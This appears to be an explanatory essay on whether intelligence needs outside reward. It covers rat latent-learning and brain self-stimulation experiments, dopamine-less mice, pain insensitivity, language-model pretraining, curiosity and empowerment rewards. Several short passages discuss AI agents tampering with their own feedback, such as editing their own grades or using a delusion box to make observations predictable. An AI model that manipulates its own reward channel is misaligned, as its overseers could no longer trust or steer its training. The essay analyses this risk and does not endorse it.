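The results were mixed. Croake lists six successful experiments of Blodgett's type and two failures, which he attributes partly to the use of dry food instead of wet mash. For experiments in which rats explored freely beforehand, he lists nine successes and two failures, but he notes that one of the nine was not statistically significant. In his 1957 thesis, *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Philip Jensen ran three studies and found one that was difficult to explain with reward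 theories and another that was difficult to explain with Tolman's.

Behaviourists also had a reply that didn't depend on hidden rewards. Clark Hull, one of the leading reward theorists, added a separate incentive term to his theory, so that food could change how a rat performs as well as what it has learned. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory textbooks and complained that many overstate what the experiments show. He counts it as an error to write that the experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, or that behaviourist theories can't explain them.

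Later researchers have mostly looked for both kinds of learning in the brain rather than asking which side was right. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* treats Tolman's maps as the starting point for research that separates planning towards a goal from habit. *Dorsal hippocampus function in learning and expressing a spatial discrimination* (2006) describes rats that first explored a maze without food and then learned which arm held food. Learning about the food required a working dorsal hippocampus, a region important for memory, but learning the layout did not. If damage can stop one kind of learning and spare the other, the two are unlikely to be a single process driven by reward.

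### Reward and punishment as messages

Even when an animal or a person gets a reward, the reward may work by providing information. Leo Postman reviewed the evidence in 1947. If punishment weakens whatever came before it, then punishing correct answers should slow learning. Tolman, Hall and Bretnall tested this by adding an electric shock to the sound that marked an answer. A shock for right answers made no significant difference, and a shock for wrong answers slowed learning. The learners apparently used the signals to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the pain mostly distracted them.

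Wallach and Henle asked people to guess which number went with each word and told them when they were right. They said that the experiment was about extra-sensory perception and that an answer that was right once might not be right the next time. People then repeated rewarded answers no more often than punished ones. When the experimenters instead said that a right answer would stay right, people repeated many more of the rewarded answers. Hearing "right" was just as pleasant in both cases, but it helped people choose later answers only in the second.

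Postman still considered the question unsettled, because an experimenter can never be sure that a reward carries no information. By then Edward Thorndike, who had based his theory of learning on reward and punishment, had given up the half about punishment. He had decided that punishment does not dependably weaken a response and that reward accounts for nearly all of the learning.

A punishment also teaches little if the learner can't find its cause. A Berkeley student named Hudson gave rats one shock as they ate from a cup mounted on a striped pattern. Most avoided the pattern days or weeks later. He noticed they seemed to look around after the shock, so for other rats he turned off the lights at the moment of the shock and dropped the cup and pattern out of sight. A large share of these rats showed no fear of the pattern the next day, and some avoided other features of the cage instead.

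### Rats with a lever to their own reward

The best-known case of animals controlling their own reward began by accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds was giving a rat brief electrical shocks through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had received the last one. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported experiments in which rats could deliver the shocks themselves. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* says the rats kept pressing a lever for the stimulation alone, at rates comparable to those for natural rewards.

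In later experiments described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), each press of a pedal sent a current into a rat's brain for at most half a second, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, the rate depended on where the electrode was. Rats pressed about 200 times an hour when it was at the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 times when it was at the back of the hypothalamus (a small region that regulates hunger and other drives), and as many as 7,000 times when it was at one site in the midbrain.

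Some of these rats had trouble stopping. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then carried on at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

Rats that can press a lever to stimulate their own brains don generally keep eating, but some starve to death when their access to food is limited to short sessions and the electrodes are in certain sites. In 1964, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer found that rats with food and stimulation available around the clock kept eating and sleeping. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one short session a day with a lever for food and a lever for stimulation, and some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus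 pressed for stimulation and let themselves starve. The popular story that these rats starve with food beside them doesn't come from Olds's article. The article reports that well-fed rats crossed a more painful electrified grid to reach stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would cross to eat, which compares two drives but doesn't make a hungry rat choose between them.

Rats that can stimulate their own brains do not always choose the strongest current available. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that both delivered stimulation, but each press of one raised the current slightly and each press of the other lowered it. Two rats, over four and six hours, switched between the levers and kept the current within fairly narrow limits. They may still have been maximising reward, because Olds found that a stronger current can spread into neighbouring areas where stimulation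 is unpleasant.

The rats could also learn a maze to get the stimulation. Olds put the pedal at the end and let hungry rats run the maze for four days. Their first run each day took over 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. They learned almost as fast as rats running for food. They had to learn the route to get this artificial reward, just as a program that can reach its score counter only by finishing a game has to learn to finish the game.

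A rat sitting at the pedal has much less to learn. In an account that HedWeb reposted in *James Olds*, Olds says that when the experimenter turned off the current, a rat pressed the pedal about seven times and went to sleep. It noticed that the pedal no longer worked but did not look for anything else.

All this happened to grown animals that could already walk, feed themselves and find their way around, so it is better evidence about how animals use their intelligence than about how intelligence develops. A more informative experiment would give rat pups a lever for brain stimulation from birth and compare what they know as adults with what other rats know. Timothy Moran, Michael Lew and Elliott Blass showed in 1981 that three-day-old pups will work for brain stimulation. This suggests that wireheading is possible early in a mammal's life, but a short test can't show how much it would stunt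 the animal's development.

### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical that certain brain cells release when an animal gets an unexpected reward, and at other times too. Many neuroscientists consider it the brain's main reward signal for learning. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice that cannot make dopamine. The mice look normal at birth, but after a couple of weeks they hardly move, stop eating and drinking, and die. Daily injections of L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, keep them alive and make them active for several hours at a time.

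Siobhan Robinson, Palmiter and two colleagues (2005) then tested whether the mice could learn during the hours without dopamine. They gave some of the mice caffeine, which gets them moving without restoring dopamine, and trained them in a T-shaped maze with food on one side. When these mice later received L-dopa, they behaved as though they already knew where the food was. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them. The result resembles latent learning, because the mice seemed to have learned where the food was before they were motivated to seek it.

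This doesn't show that a mind can develop without reward. The mice had dopamine for part of every day while they grew up. During training they still ate the food and apparently still liked it, so they probably had some other signal that the outcome was good. Dopamine also matters for other learning. In 2014 Martin Darvas, Palmiter and colleagues found that mice with about 5% of the normal dopamine in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, were very poor at learning to approach food in response to a cue.

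### People who cannot feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues studied three families from northern Pakistan and traced their form of the condition to a gene called *SCN9A*, which pain-sensing nerves need to send signals. The first case the researchers heard of was a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as a street performer. He died after jumping off a roof, before they could examine him.

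People with this form can feel touch, pressure, warmth and cold, though they usually have no sense of smell. Their intelligence is typically normal, so a person can grow up intelligent without feeling pain, one of the strongest punishments in nature.

Another form, congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis, often does involve intellectual disability. People with it also can't sweat, and young children can die of overheating. The disability is not good evidence that a lack of pain impairs intelligence, because the faulty gene, *NTRK1*, also affects the brain. It makes a receptor that pain-sensing nerves need to survive before birth, and some brain cells rely on the same receptor. Repeated high fevers may do further damage. Some people with this form have normal intelligence, although they feel no more pain than the others.

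Both groups receive negative feedback as they grow up. A child who can't feel a burn can still be hungry, sick, frightened, lonely or ashamed, can fail at a puzzle, and can see a parent's alarm at the blistered hand. So the condition shows that intelligence doesn't need physical pain, but not that it can develop without any negative feedback.

These children do have trouble learning to avoid injury. They bite their lips and tongues, walk on broken bones and burn themselves because they don't feel the pain that would signal damage as it happens. Their parents have to supply the missing information by inspecting them for injuries and teaching them rules. The children's difficulties are about as large as one would expect from the missing information alone.

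### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, explains how a training signal can come from inside the brain and still be outside the learner's control. His account, described in an Asterisk essay, divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and starts out knowing very little, and a *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which is mostly inborn and changes little during life. The steering subsystem sends the rewards and other training signals from which the learning subsystem learns. It also has some senses of its own, such as a simple visual system that reacts to faces and sudden movement before the cortex has learned what a face is.

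Byrnes's 2021 essay *Reward is not enough* gives a reason why reward should not train every part of the brain. Suppose a man is camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If this bad experience changed everything in his brain that had contributed to it, he would be less keen on camping, which is reasonable. But he would also be less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound or to recognise a spider, so he would get worse at noticing danger. According to Byrnes, this is why basic perception learns by predicting what the senses will report, without using reward, and why the regions that calculate reward learn very little.

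If that is right, the brain is evidence for the control claim and against a broad version of the reward claim. Much of an animal's intelligence comes from prediction, and the reward that trains the rest comes from circuits that the learning part can't rewrite.

People have some influence over these circuits but little direct control. Byrnes gives the example of a narrow footbridge over a ravine. He knows it is safe but is too frightened to cross, and he can't switch the fear off by deciding to. He could get used to footbridges, and other people change how they feel with alcohol or by thinking about something else, but these are slow, crude or temporary ways of setting one's own reward.

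In this account, what a person has learned can also affect their reward indirectly. Someone can feel ashamed of a mistake made in front of an admired scientist, although no inborn circuit could contain the idea of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that some learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, predict what the steering part is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when it detects a little danger but is basically safe, as in tickling. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict the laugh can later respond to a joke. The steering part uses such predictions to work out its signals, including reward. The inborn reactions keep correcting the predictions, which limits how far they can drift.

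According to Asterisk, the theory is far from validated in its details, but some evidence fits it. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as expected if many special-purpose circuits had evolved there while the cortex learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. This suggests that even a small brain uses many training signals, not a single reward.

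### The songbird that marks its own song

A young songbird seems to judge its own performance, like the pupil who marks their own exams. It memorises an older bird's song, then practises thousands of times while its brain compares each attempt with the memory, so nobody else has to listen. Asterisk reports that dopamine cells respond according to whether a note comes out closer to the remembered song or further from it.

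A young songbird is born with the instinct to copy, but it learns the song from an older bird, so the standard it compares its own singing with contains outside information. It also has to hear itself to make the comparison. In the 1960s, Masakazu Konishi showed that white-crowned sparrows sang very abnormally if they had heard an adult's song but lost their hearing before they began to practise. They could not use the song they remembered without hearing their own attempts.

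Practice changes a young songbird's singing but not its memory of the song it is learning, so the bird can't improve the match by remembering its own babble as the song. A thermostat that can set its own target could do the equivalent by changing the target to the current temperature.

Byrnes uses songbirds to show why one reward may not be enough. If good singing is rewarding, a bird that sings badly will find practice unrewarding and look for food instead, even though it most needs the practice. If bad singing is rewarding, the bird will practise a lot and get worse. Byrnes says songbirds evolved separate reward signals to solve this problem. The circuits that produce the notes get more reward for a better song, while those that govern how the bird spends its time get more reward for practising when the song is poor.

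Asterisk notes that when the bird sings to a possible mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and the bird performs the song as it currently knows it. The bird can therefore influence when it gets feedback by choosing whom to sing to, but it cannot influence whether a note was right.

### Whether brains are reinforcement learners

Neuroscientists disagree about whether to call any of this reinforcement learning. Some evidence supports the label, because some dopamine cells respond much as temporal difference learning predicts, firing more when things turn out better than the animal expected and less when they turn out worse. Kent Berridge has long argued that dopamine mainly makes animals want rewards rather than helping them learn, and Palmiter's maze results are part of the evidence for this. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued from recordings in mice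 that dopamine helps an animal work backwards from a reward to its likely cause, which is a different calculation from predicting future rewards.

Byrnes thinks that reinforcement learning is a central part of how brains choose actions, but acknowledges that some reasonable people reject even this. He objects that Silver and colleagues, who claim that reward is enough to produce intelligence, don't clearly separate learning within a lifetime from evolution. If evolution counts as a reward learner, with survival and offspring as the reward, then reward was obviously enough, because people exist. If they mean learning within a lifetime, Byrnes considers the claim mostly false of animals, which also rely on prediction and inborn circuits. He allows that one could call the combination a sophisticated reinforcement learner.

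Evolution provides some of what an animal would otherwise have to learn from rewards. Tolman's rats didn't have to learn that food is good when they are hungry, and they were born inclined to explore. No animal chooses what evolution selects for, but natural selection doesn't give an individual animal feedback on how it is doing. It affects the animal's learning only through the circuits the animal is born with. Programmers can similarly use simulated evolution to produce the reward that a software learner then trains on.

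Experiments on animals are limited in what they can show about minds in general, because nobody has raised an animal without any built-in feedback. Rats can learn a maze without food in it, and people can become intelligent without physical pain, but each of these cases removes only one signal from a brain that evolution equipped with many others. An animal with no such signals would have no reason to eat, so it would probably die before anyone could find out what it had learned, as mice without dopamine do. A machine wouldn't have this problem, because it doesn't have to feed itself. Animals as different as rats and songbirds all have built-in rewards, but they inherited much of this arrangement from common ancestors, so it is weaker evidence that intelligence requires such rewards than if each had evolved it separately.

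## Experiments in which systems learn without any outside reward

Unlike an animal, a machine doesn't need built-in rewards to survive, so it can start learning without them. The largest experiments of this kind use language models. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text (strictly, each next token, which is a word or piece of a word). It receives no reward, and nobody judges anything it writes.

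### One word of pretraining

The network gives each word *i* in its vocabulary a score *zᵢ*, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*) / Σ e^(*zⱼ*).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the word that came next. To lower it fastest, training changes each score by the step size multiplied by

*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*,

where *yᵢ* is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word.

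Imagine a vocabulary of only three words, and a text that begins "The cat slept on the" and continues with "sofa".

| Word | Probability before | Push on the score | Probability after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.283 |
| sofa | 0.3 | +0.7 | 0.564 |
| roof | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.153 |

The loss falls from 1.20 to 0.57. Real training changes the weights instead of the scores, and it takes much smaller steps because the same weights are also used to predict every other sentence.

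Every word of text thus pushes one score up and many down, much like reward and punishment, but learning from an actual reward would be slower. A learner trained by reward would guess a word according to its probabilities, get 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and scale its update by that number. It would guess "sofa" 30% of the time and then get the pushes in the table. The other 70% of the time it would get 0, and nothing would change. On average, the pushes would go in the same direction as in pretraining but be 0.3 times as large. If the learner gave the right word a probability of one in a million, it would need about a million guesses to get its first reward. Pretraining pushes that word's score up by almost the full step the first time the word appears.

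So reward is the slower method for learning to predict what comes next, contrary to the weaker version of the reward claim. Pretraining is not evidence against the other two claims, because the model did not choose the text and cannot change it.

### What prediction alone produces

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 without any reward training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model a few worked examples of a task and let it continue the text, without changing its weights. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time. It could also translate and answer trivia questions, although nobody had trained it specifically for any of these tasks.

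A model at this stage isn't reliably helpful. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained models further on human demonstrations and ratings. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. That fits Sutton's view that prediction provides no standard for which actions are right or wrong, although a few examples in the prompt were often enough to get GPT-3 to do the intended task.

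OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes development as building a predictor first and then drawing out its hidden abilities with prompts, further training and reward. It reports each model's log-perplexity, the average loss per token on text kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

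These gains look small next to the abilities that came with them, and OpenAI admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. It expects more abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70. The lowest possible loss is unknown because nobody knows how much of the text is truly unpredictable.

OpenAI's models are still getting better at predicting text, and faster than before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then saw the results of two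 years of research all at once. OpenAI also attributes most of the change to long-term research and computing investments, and a smaller part to automation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports two doubts about the curve. It may not account for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape is an artefact of the measurement.

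The models that produced the new mathematics had gone through later training, so their results don't show what prediction can do alone. In Anthropic's response to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

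| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 predicts text best, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained with far more reinforcement learning, score higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Some of it also comes from the model writing out its reasoning before it answers, which OpenAI says raises capability drastically without lowering perplexity. Anthropic's models show a smaller gain of the same kind. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

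Reward training therefore greatly improves a model that can already predict well. The figures don't separate the effects of prediction and reward, because every model in the table, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had some reward training. But GPT-3 had already learned language, some arithmetic and many facts before it had any reward training.

### A predictor that can choose what it sees

A language model in pretraining can't choose the text it learns from. If it could, it could lower its loss most easily by reading the same word over and over. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent did something similar when it used the delusion box to make its observations easy to predict. An agent that can move can get most of the same benefit without a delusion box by staying in a dark, quiet room.

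Critics raised this *dark-room problem* against the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the principle, any self-organising system in equilibrium with its surroundings must minimise a quantity called free energy. Chen discusses it as a possible internal reward, where less surprise means more reward. The free energy of an observation *o* is

*F* = −ln *p*(*o*) + *D*.

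The first term is the surprise, where *p*(*o*) is the probability that the agent's model gives to the observation. *D* is never negative, and measures how far the agent's beliefs about what caused the observation are from the best beliefs its model allows. The agent can reduce *D* by thinking, and can reduce its surprise by going where it sees what it expects. Its surprise is 0.01 when it sees darkness in a room that it expects to be dark with probability 0.99, and ln 8, or 2.08, in a wood where eight sights are equally likely, so it should stay in the room.

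Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) give the standard reply in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*. An animal's probabilities include expectations that evolution built in, so an animal that expects to be fed and active will find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. If its model gives starvation a probability of 0.001, starving has a surprise of 6.9, and the wood is a better choice than the dark room.

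This reply solves the problem by adding a goal. Setting *p*(*o*) proportional to e^(*r*(*o*)) turns any reward function *r* into an expectation, and minimising surprise is then the same as maximising reward. The expectation must also stay fixed while the rest of the system learns, which is close to the control claim. If an animal starved every day and adjusted its expectations to match, starvation would stop being surprising and the animal would have no reason to leave. Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected in 2020 that a theory explains little if it lets us assign each creature whatever expectations fit its behaviour.

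Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*, developed a different answer, in which the agent also values information. It scores a plan by

expected information gain + expected ln *p*(*o*),

where *p*(*o*) again contains its built-in preferences. A dark room has nothing to teach, so the first term is zero there. In the two-button problem with a perfect grader, the first press gains one bit and later presses gain nothing. An agent with no preferences would therefore press a button once to find out which one is good, and would then have no reason to press the good one. Information gain can drive learning without a goal, but using what it has learned takes a goal as well.

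### Rewarding surprise

Curiosity research in AI mostly reverses the sign, so that the agent gets more reward when its predictions fail. A common formula is

*r* = ‖*φ*(*s*′) − *f*(*φ*(*s*), *a*)‖².

Here *s* is what the agent sees, *a* is its action and *s*′ is what it sees next. The function *φ* condenses each image into a list of numbers, *f* predicts the next list, and the reward is the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one. One part of the system learns to predict better, while the policy learns to steer the agent to places where prediction still fails. Familiar places stop giving reward, so the policy then steers the agent elsewhere.

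In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on 54 games and simulated tasks with this reward alone. They hid the score from the agents, and also the signal that a game had ended, because that signal could have taught the agents to stay alive. The agents still collected more points than agents that acted at random in about three-quarters of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, every missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent scored points as a side effect. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels when enough copies of the game ran in parallel.

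Beating a random player takes little skill, and commercial games suit this method unusually well because designers build them so that good play leads to new scenes. When both players in the tennis game Pong were curious, they became skilful at keeping the ball in play rather than at winning points, the game's official aim. The rallies eventually got so long that they broke the game's software.

Burda and colleagues also tested a known weakness, the *noisy television*. They put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random picture. The pictures never became predictable, so they kept producing reward. Agents that also got a reward for reaching the end of the maze learned the route far more slowly with the television than without it, although some succeeded in longer runs.

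A coin toss works the same way. If the result is 0 or 1 with equal chances, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. In an unfamiliar corridor, the error may start at 1, but it falls towards zero as the agent learns the corridor. The coin eventually gives more reward than any corridor, even though the agent can learn nothing from it.

The agent didn't write its reward formula and couldn't change it or decide which picture appeared on the television. It could only choose what to look at, but that was enough to stall its learning, because the formula treated noise as if it were something to learn. The agent sought surprise and settled in front of noise it could never learn to predict, whereas an agent that avoids surprise settles in a dark room, where there is nothing to learn.

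Researchers have found several ways to reduce the problem:

- *Learning progress.* The agent gets the fall in its prediction error instead of the error itself. For the coin this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewards of this type in the early 1990s.
- *Disagreement.* The agent trains several predictors and gets reward where they disagree. With enough practice, all of them predict 0.5 for the coin, so the reward vanishes.
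- *A fixed target.* The agent predicts the output of a second network with random weights that never change. The same picture always gives the same output, so every target is learnable. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), an agent with this reward and no game score found more than half the rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which random play scores almost nothing.

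In each case the agent still computes its own reward, but the reward depends on whether the agent has anything left to learn about the world.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, ran an experiment similar to Tolman's on latent learning. Their agent controlled simulated bodies and explored wherever its predictors disagreed. It received no task reward and built a model of how its actions changed what it saw. The researchers told it how to score a task, such as walking, only after this exploration. It then practised inside its own model, without further experience of the task, and on many tasks performed nearly as well as an agent that had received the task reward throughout. As with the rats, most of what the agent needed to know didn't depend on reward, and the reward set the goal for using that knowledge.

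More recent work often uses curiosity to direct training and a separate signal to score the results. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained a language-model agent to predict how fast it would improve at each of many goals. The agent practised the goals where it expected to improve most, and the environment determined whether it had reached them. Such an agent has a lot of control over its tasks and learns better as a result. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a bonus for unexpected answers on top of the reward for correct ones, which raised their scores on competition mathematics by about three points.

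### Rewarding influence

An agent can also get reward for having options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's *empowerment* in a situation as the most information its actions can carry about what it observes next:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′).

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the action *A*, and *S*′ is the next observation. If a robot in the middle of a room can stay put or move one square in four directions, it has five distinguishable futures, and its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it has three, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. If it falls into a hole and can't move, it has only one future, and its empowerment is zero.

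An agent that maximises empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can affect what it later senses, doesn't have to be told that holes are bad. *Empowerment for continuous agent-environment systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) showed that such an agent would swing up a pendulum and balance it. The agent can move a balanced pendulum either way with little effort, whereas a hanging pendulum stays near the bottom whatever the agent does for the next moment.

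*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes a related method that produced more varied behaviour. The agent receives a random number identifying one of its skills, and a second network learns to predict the number from the agent's behaviour. The agent gets more reward when the prediction is right, so the skills have to become recognisably different. Simulated animals learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. On some standard tasks, one of the skills solved the task, although the agent had never received the task's reward. Someone still had to look through the skills to find it, because the method doesn't distinguish useful skills from pointless ones.

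Empowerment rewards an agent for control over everything it can sense. Random television pictures that change whatever the agent does add nothing to its empowerment, but a television with 16 channels and a working remote control adds up to 4 bits, however dull the channels are. The same reward would also draw an agent towards its own feedback channel. If the agent could type any of 1,000 grades into its memory, and the grade counted as part of what it observed, this ability would add about 10 bits. Empowerment is therefore an unsafe reward for a learner that can change its own grades.

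Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used empowerment, an agent's influence over its environment, as a measurement in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They estimated it for agents that played language games and browsed the web, and found that it strongly correlated with how well the agents did at their tasks. This makes it plausible that influence and competence go together, but it doesn't show that training for influence produces competence.

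### Where an internal reward comes from

Someone has to choose these formulas, though in nature evolution does it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review evidence that animals are born curious. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. Other monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window, and some hungry rats chose to explore an unfamiliar place rather than eat.

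Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that these animals learned to explore because exploring had led to food, as a behaviourist might say. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they have had time to learn such a connection. Second, when an animal learns to value a signal because food follows it, that value fades unless food still follows at least now and then. The appeal of exploring doesn't fade in this way.

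They turned this account into a search problem. Let *F* be a fitness function, which scores a whole lifetime *h* in the way that reproductive success does for an animal. The search tries many reward functions, lets an agent learn from each one in a range of environments, and keeps the function with the best average fitness:

*r*\* = argmax E[*F*(*h*)].

The agent learns only from *r* and never sees *F*.

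*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, describes an agent in a small grid with two boxes that could hold food. The agent's fitness was the number of times it ate. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. An agent with that function kept opening the empty boxes, which looked like play, and was good at opening them by the time food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating would have had nothing to learn from until then.

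The best reward for a learner with limited time can differ from the goal its designer has in mind, and it can also work for other learners. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) adjusted a reward function over many agent lifetimes. They found that it could be used to train different kinds of agent, and that it still worked after they changed how the agents' actions affected the world.

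The agents in these experiments receive no outside reward during their lives, but an outside score determined which reward function they started with. Outside scores also play a partial role in curiosity research. Burda and colleagues compared several versions of *φ* and reported which did best on game scores, so the scores influenced the choice of method even though no agent saw them. This can add very little information, however. Choosing the best of 1,000 reward functions provides at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. An agent that learns its way around a world has to get nearly all its knowledge of that world from its own observations.

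### After the teacher leaves

In 2015, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, three researchers at Facebook, proposed training a machine until it could keep learning without rewards. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* describes a kindergarten in which a scripted teacher would set simple language tasks and give a reward of 1 or −1. The negative reward would speed up learning by steering the learner away from dead ends. Rewards would become rarer as the learner improved, and might stop completely in its "adulthood". The researchers hoped that by then it would have learned to be curious and would keep acquiring skills for their own sake.

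Mikolov and colleagues described a plan and reported no results. In their roadmap, the learner first earns rewards for repeating characters and following commands, and only later becomes able to read and learn from large amounts of text. Modern language models developed in almost the opposite order, learning from text first and getting rewards afterwards.

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) tested what happens when the rewards stop. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles, and a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, while turning on the spot carried none. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary reinforcement learner had become good at the task by then, but its performance quickly dropped to zero.

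The penalty for moving explains much of this. If the green square is three steps away, the trip yields a reward of 0.4 − 0.135 = 0.265 with the caregiver there and −0.135 without, so without the caregiver the best policy is to stay still. The agent was still getting negative feedback, which taught it to stop going to the green square.

A second agent had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards, and after the caregiver left, the agent used these predictions as its reward. It kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. This internal reward also let agents learn a harder task. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle, removed the caregiver and put them in grids with five obstacles. Agents that kept learning from the internal reward did significantly better than agents whose weights were frozen. Over ten runs, the agents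 that kept learning didn't differ significantly from agents that still had the real caregiver.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping another player by moving a boulder that blocked the player's way. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the agent with the internal reward kept helping, while the agent without one stopped.

The quality of the internal reward depended on how much data the reward network was trained on. Each doubling of the number of rewards observed cut the network's prediction error by roughly a factor of ten. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward went up after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the green square less often. It kept repeating loops that the network wrongly scored as good. Nothing corrected these mistakes, because the network had stopped learning from the caregiver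 while the agent kept learning from the network.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready to be independent when the benefit of one more reward from the caregiver is smaller than the burden of giving it. In their setting, outside reward is therefore necessary only temporarily. The question of whether the learner can control its feedback then applies to its stored copy of the reward, which has to persist through later learning.

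Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studied how to protect such a copy. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had suggested giving machines maternal instincts. In Balogh's small simulated world, the machine starts as the child, and a "mother" network teaches it to care about other people. People get thirsty, and the child can either bring them water, which is sometimes poisoned, or do a task of its own for reward. The mother network stops harmful actions while it is present, and the child learns to score each action between 0 and 1 for how acceptable it is to the person affected.

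Balogh proves that a learner can't get this kind of care from its own goal alone. If neither its goal nor its inputs depend on what happens to the other person, swapping the labels for harmful and harmless outcomes doesn't change how the learner develops. By the same reasoning, a grade the learner gives itself carries no information about the buttons.

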